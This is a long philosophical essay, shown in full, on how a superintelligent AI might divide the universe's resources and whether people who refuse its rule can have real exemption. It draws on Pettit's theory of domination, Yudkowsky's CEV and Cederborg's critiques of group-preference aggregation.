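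Avoiding envy is far harder. Aziz and Mackenzie (2016) found the first procedure that works for any number of people and has a fixed limit on its number of steps. For *n* people, the limit is *n* raised to the power *n*, repeated to form a tower of six *n*'s. Even for three people, that number is too long to write out. The procedure might finish sooner, but no one could rely on it to divide the universe among eight billion people. Peterson and colleagues accept that dividing space equally remains an unsolved problem.

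An auction avoids most of these steps. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined castaways who receive equal numbers of clamshells and bid for everything on their island. When the bidding settles, nobody envies anyone else's purchases, because they could have bought the same things for the same price. An AI could run such an auction for the whole universe. People would then have shares of equal market value, but they might not be equally satisfied. If thousands of people wanted Ruth's valley, she might have to spend everything she had to keep it, while someone who liked empty deserts could buy a continent.

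### Why anyone might be entitled to a share

Peterson and colleagues defend guaranteed shares mainly as a way to keep civilization serving people, while left-libertarian philosophers think people have a right to such shares. Left-libertarians agree with Nozick that each person owns themselves, so nobody may force someone else to work for them. But they conclude that no one starts with a better claim to the land or the stars than anyone else, because nobody made them.

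In *An Essay on Rights* (1994), Hillel Steiner argues that each person is entitled to an equal share of the value of natural resources. People who take more than that owe the difference to those who have less. If Ruth's land would rent for £5,000 a year without her walls and drains, and an equal share were worth £3,000, she would owe £2,000. Owners owe much less under Nozick's reading of the Lockean proviso.

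Peter Vallentyne distinguishes equal shares from a version of left-libertarianism that aims at an equal opportunity for a good life, and so would give more to people with poor health or few talents. Ruth's labourer, who has a bad back, might then receive more than she does, though somebody would have to judge how much his back had reduced his opportunity.

This argument suits Ruth because it doesn't depend on her consent, her usefulness or her membership of anything. She could reject the AI completely and still have a claim on the sunlight. But her claim may be smaller than one would expect from the number of galaxies. A distant star is worthless to a shepherd without machines to reach it, and whoever built the machines could argue that they create most of the star's value. A left-libertarian can reply that once the machines exist, people would pay a great deal for the right to use an untouched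 star, and that this payment belongs to everyone. That is a good reply, but it still lets the builders charge for the machines.

It also fits badly with a one-time division. A child born the day after Inheritance Day would own only what others gave her, even though her parents did no more to make the stars than she did. But if every newborn had a new claim, Drexler's problem with population growth would return.

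### Whether people should be able to sell

Ruth could lose her share if she were free to sell it, so Peterson and colleagues advise against giving people full control from the start. They would release some resources immediately and hold most in trust, as wealthy parents do for children too young to manage an inheritance. The trust is meant to protect people from foolish early mistakes with a kind of property nobody has managed before.

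The trusts are paternalistic. A share was supposed to spare Ruth from asking permission, but for years she would have to wait for a trustee to hand most of it over. A trust that released a tenth every decade would at least let her plan. One that released the share only when the trustee thought she was ready would be much worse, especially if the trustee was the AI.

*AI 2040* (2026), a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a plan to divide space through tickets. One reader estimates each person's expected share at about a ten-billionth of everything reachable. According to *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* (2026), owners could trade their claims for assets on Earth, perhaps after a waiting period. The plan also considers reserving 10 percent of resources for people who behaved altruistically, and releasing 10 percent of resources now, 10 percent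 in a century and 10 percent in a millennium.

The critique's objection is that wealthy people would buy up the galaxies, as happened with companies in Russia after the Soviet Union fell. Ordinary Russians received vouchers for shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled much of what had been public. Peterson and colleagues describe a more encouraging case in Poland, where 27 million people received vouchers in competing investment funds, each primarily responsible for modernizing particular companies.

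A rough calculation suggests that there is enough money on Earth to persuade more than a small minority of people to sell their galaxies, though one reader of *AI 2040* doubted it. The world's assets total about $500 trillion. If buyers offered a tenth of that for all 20 billion galaxies, each galaxy would fetch $2,500, and a person with two and a half of them would get $6,250. Ruth might dismiss the offer, but for hundreds of millions of people it would be several years' income.

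How much this matters depends on what a person could do with the extra galaxies. According to the critique, resources ultimately limit how long a person can keep living and thinking, so someone with a thousand galaxies might live about a thousand times as long as someone with one. Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* expresses less concern, treating lasting capture by oligarchs as a narrow possibility between annihilation and plenty.

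To prevent shares from being bought up, the critique would forbid people to sell them, borrow against them or lease them for a thousand years. It compares this to existing bans on selling organs or pension rights. Such a ban would keep the labourer from ending up with nothing, but it would also stop him from swapping a distant galaxy for a farm next to Ruth's. The Coase theorem would no longer help, because it relies on trade to correct a bad first division. A partial ban seems better, where nobody could sell a minimum share but everyone could trade the rest.

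The critique also suggests allocating only the resources within 1,000 light years now, and assigning each further shell, 1,000 light years thick, later by a competition or a civic process. If matter were spread evenly, the second shell would hold seven times as much as the first, and the first would hold only a thousandth of everything within 10,000 light years. Early mistakes would affect very little of the total. Later rounds could also include people born after the first one. A commenter pointed out that this would reward anyone who cloned themselves. The author replied that the rules could count all of a person's clones as one entity, but that would not address large families.

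All of these plans need someone to enforce the property titles. Finney noted that settlers can defend land they live on, but distant owners may hold deeds that nobody respects. *On Owning Galaxies* doubts that property rights would survive superintelligence.

### People who care what happens everywhere

Even perfectly secure shares would not satisfy everyone. The Arbital commenter accepts that growth could end most conflict among people who only want happy, normal lives. But many people also care what happens in the rest of the world, and doing what one of them wants there uses resources that others want for something else. The commenter thinks these are the preferences that really matter from an altruistic point of view.

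Suppose Ines wants no animal to live on a farm anywhere. Her share lets her keep farms out of one eight-billionth of the universe, but she cares just as much about the rest. She might do better by trading. Most people may have far more than they can use, so some might promise never to farm animals in exchange for one star. If Ines had 50 stars and kept one, she could trade the rest for 49 promises. If 1 percent of humanity shared her view and made the same trade, they could get about 3.9 billion promises, from nearly half of everyone else.

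That is much more than they would get by managing their own shares, and a vote might give them nothing. But it works only if other people don't care much about farming. Ruth wouldn't sell for any number of stars, and anyone who wanted more farms could bid against Ines. Paying for promises would also encourage people who had never thought of keeping animals to threaten to start.

The reader of *AI 2040* who doubted that many people would sell also worried about giving large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics. One reply was that the plan includes rules against slavery and torture, and might add a right to leave. The same reply compared the plan to religious toleration, which has worked better than fighting over whose faith should prevail, and predicted that dogmatic settlers would change their minds within a few thousand years. Another reader objected that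 believers could tell their AIs to keep them faithful, and that the practice might spread as a way of showing loyalty. This seems a serious problem for the comparison, since toleration has had time to soften beliefs partly because people couldn't make their own beliefs permanent.

*Liberalism Forever* (2026) defends liberal institutions for a far future that includes large-scale settlement of space, and it separates the question of which institutions are best from which outcomes are best. A supporter of shares could similarly tell Ines that no arrangement can grant everyone's wishes for the whole universe, because those wishes contradict one another, but that shares at least give each person the same means to pursue theirs. But this treats Ines's wish to spare animals like Bob's wish to punish heretics. A rule against torture would stop Bob from hurting anyone on his own share, and a similar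 rule for animals would give Ines much of what she wants but take away Ruth's flock.

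## The case that exemption is an allotment decided by others

If a rule protecting animals applied to every share, Ruth would lose her flock to a decision she took no part in. Other people would also have decided the size of her share, the borders of an enclave and the ban in an AI-free galaxy. A critic can conclude that she was only ever offered an *allotment*, a reserved share or enclave whose size and terms are set by someone other than its holder, rather than an exemption from the AI's rule.

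The complaint is clearest if Ruth refuses to be consulted as well as governed. So far the AI has counted her wishes whether she liked it or not. Suppose she objects to the AI imagining a wiser Ruth and acting on what that Ruth would want, and the AI agrees to leave her out of the extrapolation base, the group of people whose wishes it extrapolates. She is then exempt from the AI's decisions, and her wishes no longer help determine them.

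### The argument in five steps

1. Every exemption has terms. They settle who qualifies, where they may live, how much they get, which technologies they may use and what happens to their descendants.
2. The wish to be left alone doesn't determine these terms, so someone has to choose them.
3. Under an idealized-value target, the AI makes that choice, and it acts for the included.
4. An excluded person's wishes don't shape what the AI chooses.
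5. Therefore a person who is both excluded and exempt lives on terms they had no part in setting.

The first two steps are hard to deny. The request "Leave me alone in my valley" leaves open whether the valley includes the stream, the air above it and the lithium underneath. Ruth could answer these questions herself, but Fred would answer them differently, and somebody would have to decide between their answers. Step 4 only restates what exclusion means. The dead are in this position under CEV. According to Arbital, the AI could still count the physicist Leo Szilard, but only if a supermajority of living people's idealized wishes favoured it.

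The argument depends most on step 3, because it claims both that the AI has the final decision and that it decides on behalf of the included. A singleton controls the allocation of territory, so the first claim is true unless someone bound the AI before it took power. The second claim still allows Ruth some part in setting the terms, since the included might want the AI to ask her where she would like her fence. But the AI would ask only because other people wanted it to, and it could stop if their wishes changed.

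### Why Yudkowsky wouldn't start from individual wishes

An AI that served each person separately would avoid step 3, since nobody else's wishes would affect Ruth's valley. Yudkowsky rejected this design as a starting point because the programmers would first have to write the rules on what counts as an individual and how wishes interact. Since each person's wishes would govern only that person's affairs, nobody's wishes could change the rules afterwards, and any mistake in them would be permanent.

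He gives the example of a six-month-old baby. Its parents expect it to grow into a human adult, but the baby's own mind contains no such plan. An AI that extrapolated the baby's wishes alone might turn it into something very capable that never became recognizably human. The parents would be horrified, but the rules would give them no say over another individual. Under a collective process, humanity could notice the mistake and correct it. Humanity could also decide later whether chimpanzees should count as individuals, whereas the programmers of an individual process would have to get that decision right on the first try.

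Yudkowsky called the move to individual wishes a one-way hatch, because a collective process can turn itself into an individual one but not the reverse. Individuals could agree to pool their decisions again, but only if everyone consented. If each of 8 billion people independently had just a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the probability of unanimous agreement would be about *e*⁻⁸, or 1 in 3,000.

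This supports the allotment argument at step 2. Even the design that most respects individuals needs terms that come before any individual's wishes, and Yudkowsky would have humanity as a whole set them. But he objected only to starting with individual wishes. He thought they would make sense as a final arrangement, and he guessed that whatever replaced CEV would include a bill of rights, perhaps one that later generations could never repeal. Humanity could therefore eventually give Ruth complete authority over her valley.

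If nobody could then return to a collective process, the included couldn't take the valley back when they changed their minds. That permanence makes the individual design dangerous at the beginning, but it would also make her exemption secure. She would still hold the valley on terms other people chose, and if they had put the fence in the wrong place, it would stay there.

### Nobody chose the terms of ordinary property either

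Ruth inherited her 50 hectares from her grandmother under laws neither of them wrote, and a surveyor drew the boundary before either was born. If living on terms set by others makes her valley an allotment, then every other farm is one too, and her valley was one long before the AI arrived.

Changing the terms wouldn't help. The commenter on Arbital who doubted that any division of resources stands out imagines becoming dictator of the world tomorrow and trying not to be a jerk about it. People could justifiably object to an equal redistribution of everything, but also to doing nothing. They can't avoid the problem by refusing all government, either. *Domination and Subordination*, by the philosopher Philip Pettit (2026), treats the fact that everyone must live under some state as a historical necessity, not as a sign that any particular state has power over them.

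This is a good reply to the complaint that Ruth didn't choose her terms, since hardly anyone ever has. It is weaker if she is worried about who can change them. To take her land today, a government would normally need a law or an official order. She could fight it in court, vote against the politicians responsible, or move abroad. The AI could move the fence overnight, and she would have no court to go to. Governments have done much the same to reservations whose borders indigenous peoples had little part in drawing. So her complaint is better directed at the AI's continuing power over the fence than at whoever first put it up.

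### A master who never interferes

Pettit's theory of freedom fits this complaint. In his account, one agent *dominates* another if it can interfere at will in the other's choices, by removing an option, replacing it or misrepresenting it. He considers domination seriously objectionable when it affects *basic liberties*, the choices people need in order to live well in their society, such as where to live and whom to associate with. An employer who could fire a worker for her political opinions dominates her even if he lets her speak freely at election time, because she speaks with his permission.

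The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives two examples that explain why many people find this view persuasive. A slave who learns to read his master's moods may avoid most beatings, but few would say that he is becoming freer. Suppose, too, that an empire neglects a distant colony, which then wins independence and elects a government that passes more laws than the empire ever did. The colonists face more interference, yet most of us would say they have gained freedom. Joseph Priestley made a similar point in 1769 about the lightly taxed American colonists, writing that the power that could make them pay one penny could make them pay their last.

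Ruth's valley is like the neglected colony. She can be subject to the AI's power without noticing it, because on Pettit's account a person can find out years later that someone dominated them all along. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies the theory to everyone who lives alongside a friendly superintelligence. He argues that the pets of kind owners are still pets. Citizens' final check on a government is that they can overthrow it, and nobody could overthrow this AI.

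The philosopher Niko Kolodny rejects Pettit's diagnosis and thinks the real complaint is about being another person's inferior. By that standard Ruth can't be the AI's inferior, since only people rank above or below one another, though she might be the inferior of the included, because the AI is carrying out their wishes. But Kolodny also seems to allow that the stronger side can remove the inferiority if it neither uses its power nor welcomes it, and the weaker side doesn't become fearful or grateful. Pettit answers him using Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. If Torvald were full of goodwill and regretted the power that the law gave him over his wife Nora, she might no longer be his inferior in Kolodny's sense, but he would still have the power.

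### An AI that is certain not to interfere

The slave's position may bother us mainly because a kind master could change his mind. The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer take roughly this view. Goldwater reports that they think the slave's lack of freedom depends on how likely the master is to interfere. If they are right, an AI that has no chance of interfering with Ruth leaves her entirely free.

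Pettit separates two reasons for concern. One is the probability that someone will interfere, which matters just as much when the threat comes from an agent that doesn't exist yet. The other is that an existing agent has power over you, which he thinks remains a concern however unlikely the agent is to use that power. A guarantee of non-interference removes the first concern completely, so the second can be judged by itself.

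Sparrow thinks it is still worth a great deal, because the AI could harm us if it wanted to, but he admits that this case pushes such intuitions to their limits. He also says that human freedom would be safe only if the AI could not act against our interests, presumably because its design prevented it from wanting to. The difference between an AI that is guaranteed never to want to take the valley and one that is incapable of wanting to is very small, and Ruth would struggle to say what she gains from it.

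Suppose the AI is certain to leave Ruth alone because the included want it to and it always does what they want. That would not protect her if they changed their minds. They would hold the power over her and use it through the AI, so Pettit's objection applies in full.

Now suppose that the AI's design rules out touching the valley, that everyone knows this, and that nobody can change the design, not even the people who aren't exempt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two tests for whether power is *arbitrary*, and therefore dominating. The AI passes the procedural test, which requires that effective rules known to everyone reliably control the power. It fails the democratic test, which requires that the people subject to the power control it themselves, because Ruth had no part in the design. I would give the procedural test more weight here, because control would help Ruth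 mainly by stopping interference, and nobody can interfere. Her remaining complaint is that she didn't choose where the boundary was drawn, but she didn't choose that before the AI either.

In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) offers a different defense of a friendly AI. Sparrow doubts that a machine with fixed limits on its desires would count as an agent, but Luck replies that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody denies that they are agents. Luck adds that Sparrow's argument would count equally against a perfectly good God, who could interfere with anyone and whom nobody could overthrow. Someone who would welcome such a God can't consistently reject the AI just because it has the same power.

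Luck concludes that we should want the best amount of freedom rather than the most, which means accepting a power that interferes only when it is right to. This may be true, but it explains why being dominated might be worth accepting, which is not Ruth's question. Such an AI would have to keep the power over her valley that a fixed limit would remove.

### Counting refusers first and letting them leave

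The argument concerns people who are both excluded and exempt, so one reply is to delay their exclusion until the terms are settled. The AI would count Ruth's idealized wishes while deciding what refusers should get, and stop counting them once she had left.

One voice among 8 billion sounds worthless, but the AI wouldn't simply count heads. If delegates bargained on people's behalf, each could spend much of a limited influence on one decision, which is how Arbital expects people who care about animals to protect them. Refusers could benefit in the same way. Suppose each person has 100 points of influence to spread over everything the AI decides, and 1 percent of humanity, 80 million people, spend 60 points each on a rule that lets refusers keep their homes. If everyone else spends half a point opposing it, the totals are:

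| | People | Points each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the rule | 80 million | 60 | 4.8 billion |
| Against the rule | 7.92 billion | 0.5 | 3.96 billion |

The refusers win, but Ruth and her 499 neighbours would have only 20,000 points left between them for the exact position of their own fence. The rest of the world could outvote them if each person put three millionths of a point against them. Refusers could therefore win a general right by being counted, while Ruth would have very little control over how it applied to her.

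After Ruth leaves, those still included might reopen the terms of leaving, because CEV can rewrite itself in successive rounds and nobody would be counting refusers by the second. The AI could prevent this by making the terms permanent, but that would also make any mistakes in them permanent, which Yudkowsky wanted to avoid. Those who stay may also object that, if Ruth's wishes counted on every subject, she would be helping to choose laws for a society she was about to leave. It would be fairer to count the wishes of people who plan to leave only on the terms of leaving.

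None of this would satisfy Ruth if she objected to the AI modelling her at all, because she would have to let it model her once to be free of it afterwards.

### Fixing the terms before the AI acts

People could instead write the terms themselves, in a treaty adopted before anyone switched the AI on. Arbital suggests something similar for CEV as a whole. Alice, Bob and Carol can agree now on what Dennis and Evelyn should do with the AI they will build later, and can set up ways to hold them to the agreement. The real Ruth, with all her present opinions, could attend the meetings and argue.

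If Ruth signed, the AI's power over her would look quite different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example of Pettit's in which Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can interfere with her drinking, but he doesn't dominate her, because he is following her instructions. An AI bound by a treaty that Ruth had helped to write would be in a similar position. The comparison is imperfect because Andrea can have her key back tomorrow, while Ruth couldn't cancel the treaty alone.

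*The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017) raises a problem for any plan that relies on the people to restrain their ruler. To be free from domination by a government, the people must be strong enough to resist it, but a people that strong can also dominate any individual. Likewise, a humanity organized well enough to restrain a superintelligence could also restrain any individual, such as a shepherd.

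Pettit replies that people can act together only where they have a shared plan. Drivers jointly avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but they can't jointly attack cyclists, because they have no shared plan for that. Likewise, a procedure for approving a treaty needn't include a way to single out Ruth. This is a fair answer about one named person, but a treaty could bar anyone who doesn't accept the AI's rule from keeping more than 2 hectares, which would take away nearly all of Ruth's land without mentioning her.

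The signatories might also be wrong. Yudkowsky guessed that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong, and ordinary negotiators may do no better. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks programming a superintelligence to promote glorious deaths in battle. A Greek treaty on exemptions would presumably have let each household keep its slaves. Some people also couldn't sign. The uncontacted tribe wouldn't know about the meetings, and anyone born later would find the terms already settled. A treaty therefore defeats the allotment argument only for those who helped make it, and even participants who were outvoted might not feel much better off.

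### Choosing without knowing which side you'll be on

Agreement is easier before people know who will benefit. Arbital compares CEV to the experimental method, which two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron can both accept, especially before they know the result. John Rawls (1971), in *A Theory of Justice*, asked what principles people would choose for their society from behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing their class, talents or beliefs about how to live. People could likewise choose the terms of exemption without knowing whether they would be included, or whether they would want anything to do with the AI.

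Yudkowsky used a weaker version of this idea. He said that before reading anyone's advice on what a superintelligence should do, he would delete their name from it. That stops Dennis from asking for the whole world. But it doesn't stop Ruth from recommending a large valley for everyone who refuses the AI, which favours her without naming her. Behind Rawls's veil, she wouldn't know whether she was a refuser, so she would also have to consider what everyone else would lose by giving up the valleys.

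What people would choose depends on how they treat risk. Suppose there are two possible sets of terms, and we can score how well people's lives go under each:

| | Supporters of the AI | Refusers |
|---|---|---|
| No land reserved for refusers | 100 | 10 |
| Land reserved for refusers | 99 | 70 |

The economist John Harsanyi argued that someone with an equal chance of being anyone would choose the highest average well-being. If 1 percent of people are refusers, the average is 99.1 without reserved land and 98.7 with it, so that person would reserve none. If 2 percent are refusers, the averages are 98.2 and 98.4, so that person would reserve the land. Ruth's valley would therefore depend on how many others felt as she did. Rawls thought that people who didn't know the odds, and had a great deal to lose, would protect themselves against ending up in the worst position. On that reasoning, refusers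 get the land even if Ruth is the only one.

This seems to me the best way to make the terms fair, but it doesn't give Ruth any control over them. Dworkin, who proposed the clamshell auction, objected to Rawls that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Ruth isn't bound by what she would have accepted behind a veil of ignorance, and she has already objected to the AI's consulting a wiser version of her. Somebody must also decide who is behind the veil, since choosers who might turn out to be sheep will want very different terms.

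### What Ruth controls under each arrangement

Ruth's control over her own life and her control over the terms can differ greatly:

| Arrangement | What Ruth controls | What others decide |
|---|---|---|
| The AI leaves her alone because the included want it to | Her daily life, while their wishes last | Whether, where and for how long it leaves her alone |
| Enclave | One vote in 500 on the charter, and whether to leave | The borders, the minimum size and what counts as harm |
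| AI-free galaxy | Whether to go, and then as much as anyone in an ordinary society | The planet, its first institutions and the ban on AI |
| Private simulated world | Nearly everything she chooses to experience | How much computing power Yampolskiy's resource allocator gives her |
| Reserved share | How to use it | Its size, whether she may sell it and, if it comes from an Inheritance Day, the date |
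| Counted first, then leaves | A tiny influence on the terms, or more if many refusers agree | Any later changes |
| Treaty before the AI | Her arguments, her vote and whether to sign | Whatever the other signatories outvote her on |
| Terms chosen behind a veil | How she lives within the terms | All the terms, though without favouring themselves |

In the private world, she has the most control over her surroundings but none over the machine that runs them. The treaty may leave her with only a few fields, but she could have argued for them herself. Which is better depends on whether she cares more about what happens in the valley or about who has the power to decide it.

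Ruth's granddaughter has less control than Ruth does under nearly all of these arrangements. She might have a vote on an enclave's charter, but she wasn't alive to sign a treaty, be counted before leaving, or refuse a place in the new galaxy. If Ruth negotiated excellent terms and made them permanent, her granddaughter would live on an allotment Ruth had fixed.

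## A say over what the AI wants for you, instead of exemption

All the arrangements so far try to keep the AI's decisions away from Ruth, and other people set most of their terms. She might do better to ask for influence over what the AI wants instead of distance from it, because an AI that wished her well would be less dangerous nearby than a hostile one would be even very far away.

Yudkowsky and Cederborg both try to protect people through the AI's goals. Yudkowsky gives humanity as a whole influence over those goals, while Cederborg would give each person some influence.

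### CEV's escape hatch

Yudkowsky complained that people who proposed moral rules for AIs never asked what would happen if they had picked the wrong ones. An AI built to obey ten commandments would keep obeying them even while humanity screamed. He thought CEV needed no separate emergency exit, because the AI's task is to find out what people would want, which might include wanting it to stop. If humanity's extrapolated wishes opposed having an AI act on them, the AI would replace itself with whatever people wanted instead, or shut down. It would also act on objections it could foresee, so that "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now."

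The exit also covers Ruth's objection to being modelled. Yudkowsky considers an AI that learns to predict people and then predicts that they wouldn't want a machine without an immortal soul to predict them. The project would then fail early and harmlessly.

But the AI would stop only if humanity as a whole objected. If Ruth objects and nearly everyone else is content, it carries on. Her best hope is that Yudkowsky's rules require less agreement to stop something than to make it happen, and least of all to stop something narrow. Keeping the AI out of one valley is about as narrow as a request can be. However, Yudkowsky doesn't say how many people must object, and if one person were enough, Fred could also block a hospital in the next village.

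By the time he published those rules, he had also changed his mind about them. He now thought that a strong enough majority might need to rewrite the AI's starting design without compromising, because "it's almost impossible to get rid of compromise" if you must compromise on how to do it. This would let humanity repair a bad design quickly, but it would also weaken the protection that compromise gives to minorities, including a single person like Ruth.

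### Dave and his knuckles

Cederborg wants each person to have meaningful influence over the preferences the AI adopts about them. He argues that once a powerful and clever AI wants to hurt Steve, no safeguard will reliably stop it, because it will think of attacks that no human designer could foresee. Steve therefore needs influence while the AI is still forming its preferences about him.

In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg argues that no AI that does what a group wants can give each member a say over what it wants for them. In the paper's example, Dave, a heretic in an earlier example, now only cracks his knuckles. He wants to keep enjoying it, and everyone else wants him to stop enjoying it. The AI could change him without side effects. Everyone feels equally strongly and agrees about everything else, and nobody has an opinion on personal autonomy. They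 all accept that the group's will is for the cracking to stop.

If the AI changes Dave, it has adopted a preference about him that he couldn't influence. If it leaves him alone, it isn't doing what the group wants under any reasonable definition. So it can't both do what the group wants and give Dave meaningful influence. Cederborg never specifies how much influence is "meaningful", but Dave has to prevail even when everyone else opposes him, which amounts to a veto.

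The example leaves out other people's tolerance, which would probably protect Dave in real life. Many people think that what a man does with his knuckles is his own business, and CEV would count that opinion. Humanity could even use the escape hatch to replace CEV with an AI that gave everyone Dave's veto. But in either case Dave's safety would depend on other people's tolerance, and Cederborg wants him to be safe without it.

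A defender of CEV might reply that a group's will, if read correctly, would never be so bad for the group's members. Cederborg thinks this treats the group as a person who already exists and could object. He compares the group to Gregg, who wants to upload his mind to a computer and leave none of his living cells behind. The death of the cells wouldn't mean that the AI had misunderstood Gregg. A group can likewise want something terrible for its members. It also has no will for the AI to misread until somebody chooses a rule for settling disagreements, and different rules put different people in charge.

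One such rule is the *Condorcet criterion*, under which an option that would beat every other in a head-to-head vote must win. Suppose 51 percent of people agree about everything and would mildly like to see the rest suffer. Under this rule, the AI would hurt the other 49 percent as much as it could, however desperately they objected.

Another rule rescales everyone's preferences to have the same variance and then adds them up. Suppose there are *N* options, and an ordinary person finds half of them good and half bad. After rescaling, a good option is worth 2 points more to that person than a bad one. If a man wants exactly one option and finds all the others equally worthless, his option is worth about √*N* points more to him than any other. With a million options that is 1,000 points, enough to balance 500 ordinary people who oppose him. With about 2.6 × 10²⁰ options, he could balance all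 8 billion. An AI choosing among possible futures has far more options than that, so Cederborg concludes that this man would get whatever he wanted.

### Sen's prude

The conflict between Dave and the group resembles a well-known theorem. The economist Amartya Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, looked for a rule that would combine individual rankings into a choice for society and meet three conditions:

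- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works whatever rankings people have.
- *The weak Pareto principle*: if everyone prefers one option to another, society does too.
- *Minimal liberalism*: at least two people each get to decide between one pair of options, such as whether their own walls are pink or white.

Sen proved that no rule can meet all three and always leave society with a best option. In his example, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, and either a prude, a lewd man or nobody will read it. The prude would prefer that nobody read it, but he would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man would most like the prude to have to read it.

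| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it |
| Lewd man | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it | Nobody reads it |

The prude would rather nobody read the book than read it himself. That choice is his own business, so society must prefer nobody reading it to the prude reading it. The lewd man would rather read it than have nobody read it, and that choice is his own business too, so society must prefer the lewd man reading it to nobody reading it. But both men would rather the prude read it than the lewd man, and by the Pareto principle society must agree. Every option therefore loses to another.

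Dave's case involves no such circle. Because he disagrees with everyone else, the group has no unanimous preference and the Pareto principle doesn't apply, so an AI could leave him alone without violating any of Sen's conditions. It would violate only the much stronger requirement that an AI follow the group even when one person objects. Cederborg's result is therefore less surprising than Sen's. It follows almost directly from what it means to do what a group wants, while Sen derives his conflict from unanimity, which few people would want an AI to ignore.

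The theorem also points to a possible problem with Cederborg's own proposal. If the AI disregarded each man's views on what the other reads, the circle would disappear and the lewd man would get the book. But both men would have preferred the prude to read it, so protecting each man's control over his own reading would leave both with a result they like less. They could fix this by agreeing that the prude will read the book if the lewd man doesn't, but the AI might then have to monitor the prude's reading to enforce the agreement.

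### Bargaining against a random dictator

Arbital's version of CEV uses a *parliamentary model*, which Bostrom proposed for someone unsure which moral theory is right. In his model, each theory has delegates who bargain over what the person should do. In Arbital's version, the delegates represent people and bargain as though the AI will draw lots to settle the vote, although it never does. Each delegate must therefore allow for any other becoming dictator. This protects minorities, because even a 51 percent majority can't count on winning and has a reason to compromise.

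In 2023, after Cederborg pointed out that it also favours people who want to hurt others, Yudkowsky added a note showing how large the advantage could be. In his example, 1 percent of people would create hell for everyone but themselves, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1 to everyone else and nothing at all is worth 0, a random dictator gives them an expected value of

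0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01.

They would do better with nothing, so the 1 percent can demand every resource in the universe in return for not creating hell.

Smaller groups could also demand a great deal. If a fraction *p* of people want hell, everyone else expects (1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 1 − 101*p*. Suppose that giving up a tenth of the future's resources costs people a tenth of its value. They would then give up as much as 101*p* of the future to avoid the lottery:

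| Share of people who want hell | Expected value for everyone else | How much of the future they could demand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 0.899 | 10.1 percent |
| 0.5 percent | 0.495 | 50.5 percent |
| 1 percent | −0.01 | All of it |

Each of them has about a hundred times the influence their numbers would justify. Bluffing wouldn't work, because the delegates represent what people really want. Cederborg suggests the danger was easy to miss because moral theories seldom call for harming one another, whereas some people want to hurt others.

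One reader of *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* thought the problem was unlikely to matter in practice. The reader argued that true fanatics are rare and that minds designed for well-being could probably feel happiness about as intense as their suffering. If hell were only as bad as heaven is good, everyone else's expected value would be 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, and the fanatical 1 percent could demand only 2 percent of the future. The reader also guessed that nobody would still want eternal torture after reflection. Cederborg replied that even without fanatics, Steve would have no say over what the AI wanted for him.

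Yudkowsky accepted the calculation as more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a flaw, potentially including himself, wasn't smart enough to implement CEV. But dropping the random dictator without replacing it would again let a bare majority do as it liked.

Ruth does badly under both a vote and a lottery. A majority can outvote her, and she has a one in 8 billion chance of winning the lottery. Nobody has to offer her anything, because she would do nothing terrible if she won.

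### Which wishes are about Ruth

Cederborg's earlier post suggests how each person could have a say over what the AI wants for them. The AI would count a preference about Steve, for example, only if the preference showed concern for his well-being or if he would approve of counting it. Everyone would have the same protection. Nobody could extract concessions by wanting to torture Steve, because the AI would ignore that wish from the start.

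The rule works well against malice, but other people might have many different wishes that affect Ruth:

| Someone's wish | Is it about Ruth? | Does the AI count it if she objects? |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth should suffer for refusing the AI | Yes | No |
| Ruth should take the medicine, for her own good | Yes | Yes, because it shows concern for her |
| Nobody should keep sheep | Only because she is a shepherd | Unclear |
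| The river should have a dam, for electricity | No | Yes |

The medicine is a serious problem because Ruth wants protection from people's help, not their hatred. If Dave's neighbours were worried about his joints, the AI could count their wish too. Removing the exception for well-being would suit Ruth better, but the AI would still have to judge what she would approve of. If it asked a wiser version of her, she would have the same problem as before.

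The wish about sheep raises a harder problem. Ines opposes all animal farming and would want the ban even if Ruth had never been born. That suggests her wish isn't about Ruth, although Ruth would lose her flock just as surely as if it were. Someone who did want Ruth gone could also disguise that wish as a general rule, such as that nobody should live above 300 metres. The AI might see through the disguise, but it couldn't dismiss Ines's wish on those grounds, because she is sincere.

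A reader suggested to Cederborg that people could have everyone's knowledge of them deleted, so that nobody could even refer to them. Cederborg answered that this wouldn't help, because the fanatics want every heretic punished and have nothing personal against any of them. So his rule can protect Dave the heretic only if it treats a wish about all heretics as a wish about Dave.

But then a wish about all shepherds is also about Ruth, and she can veto Ines's ban. The factory owner can also veto a limit on the haze that dims Ruth's valley, because that limit is a wish about factory owners. Nearly every law refers to the people it binds. If each of them had a veto, the AI could enforce almost no laws, but without vetoes, a majority could target Ruth by making a rule for everyone. Cederborg accepts that it will often be unclear whether a design gives people the influence he wants, and these cases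 suggest that the uncertainty affects some of the decisions Ruth cares about most.

### Protection from targeting but not from side effects

The dam would be a problem even if the AI could classify every wish correctly. In *A necessary Membrane formalism feature* (2024), Cederborg describes someone who cares deeply about how any AI treats a certain historical monument. The AI may treat it differently from how that person wants, without meaning any harm, and the person may then wish there were no AI. Cederborg doesn't try to prevent this, because other people may care just as much about the same monument, and the AI can't give all of them control over it. Everyone can, without contradiction, have control over the AI's preferences about themselves.

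Ruth would therefore get something close to freedom from deliberate interference, but again no protection from side effects like the dam. The difference is that she would influence the AI earlier, while it is still forming its aims.

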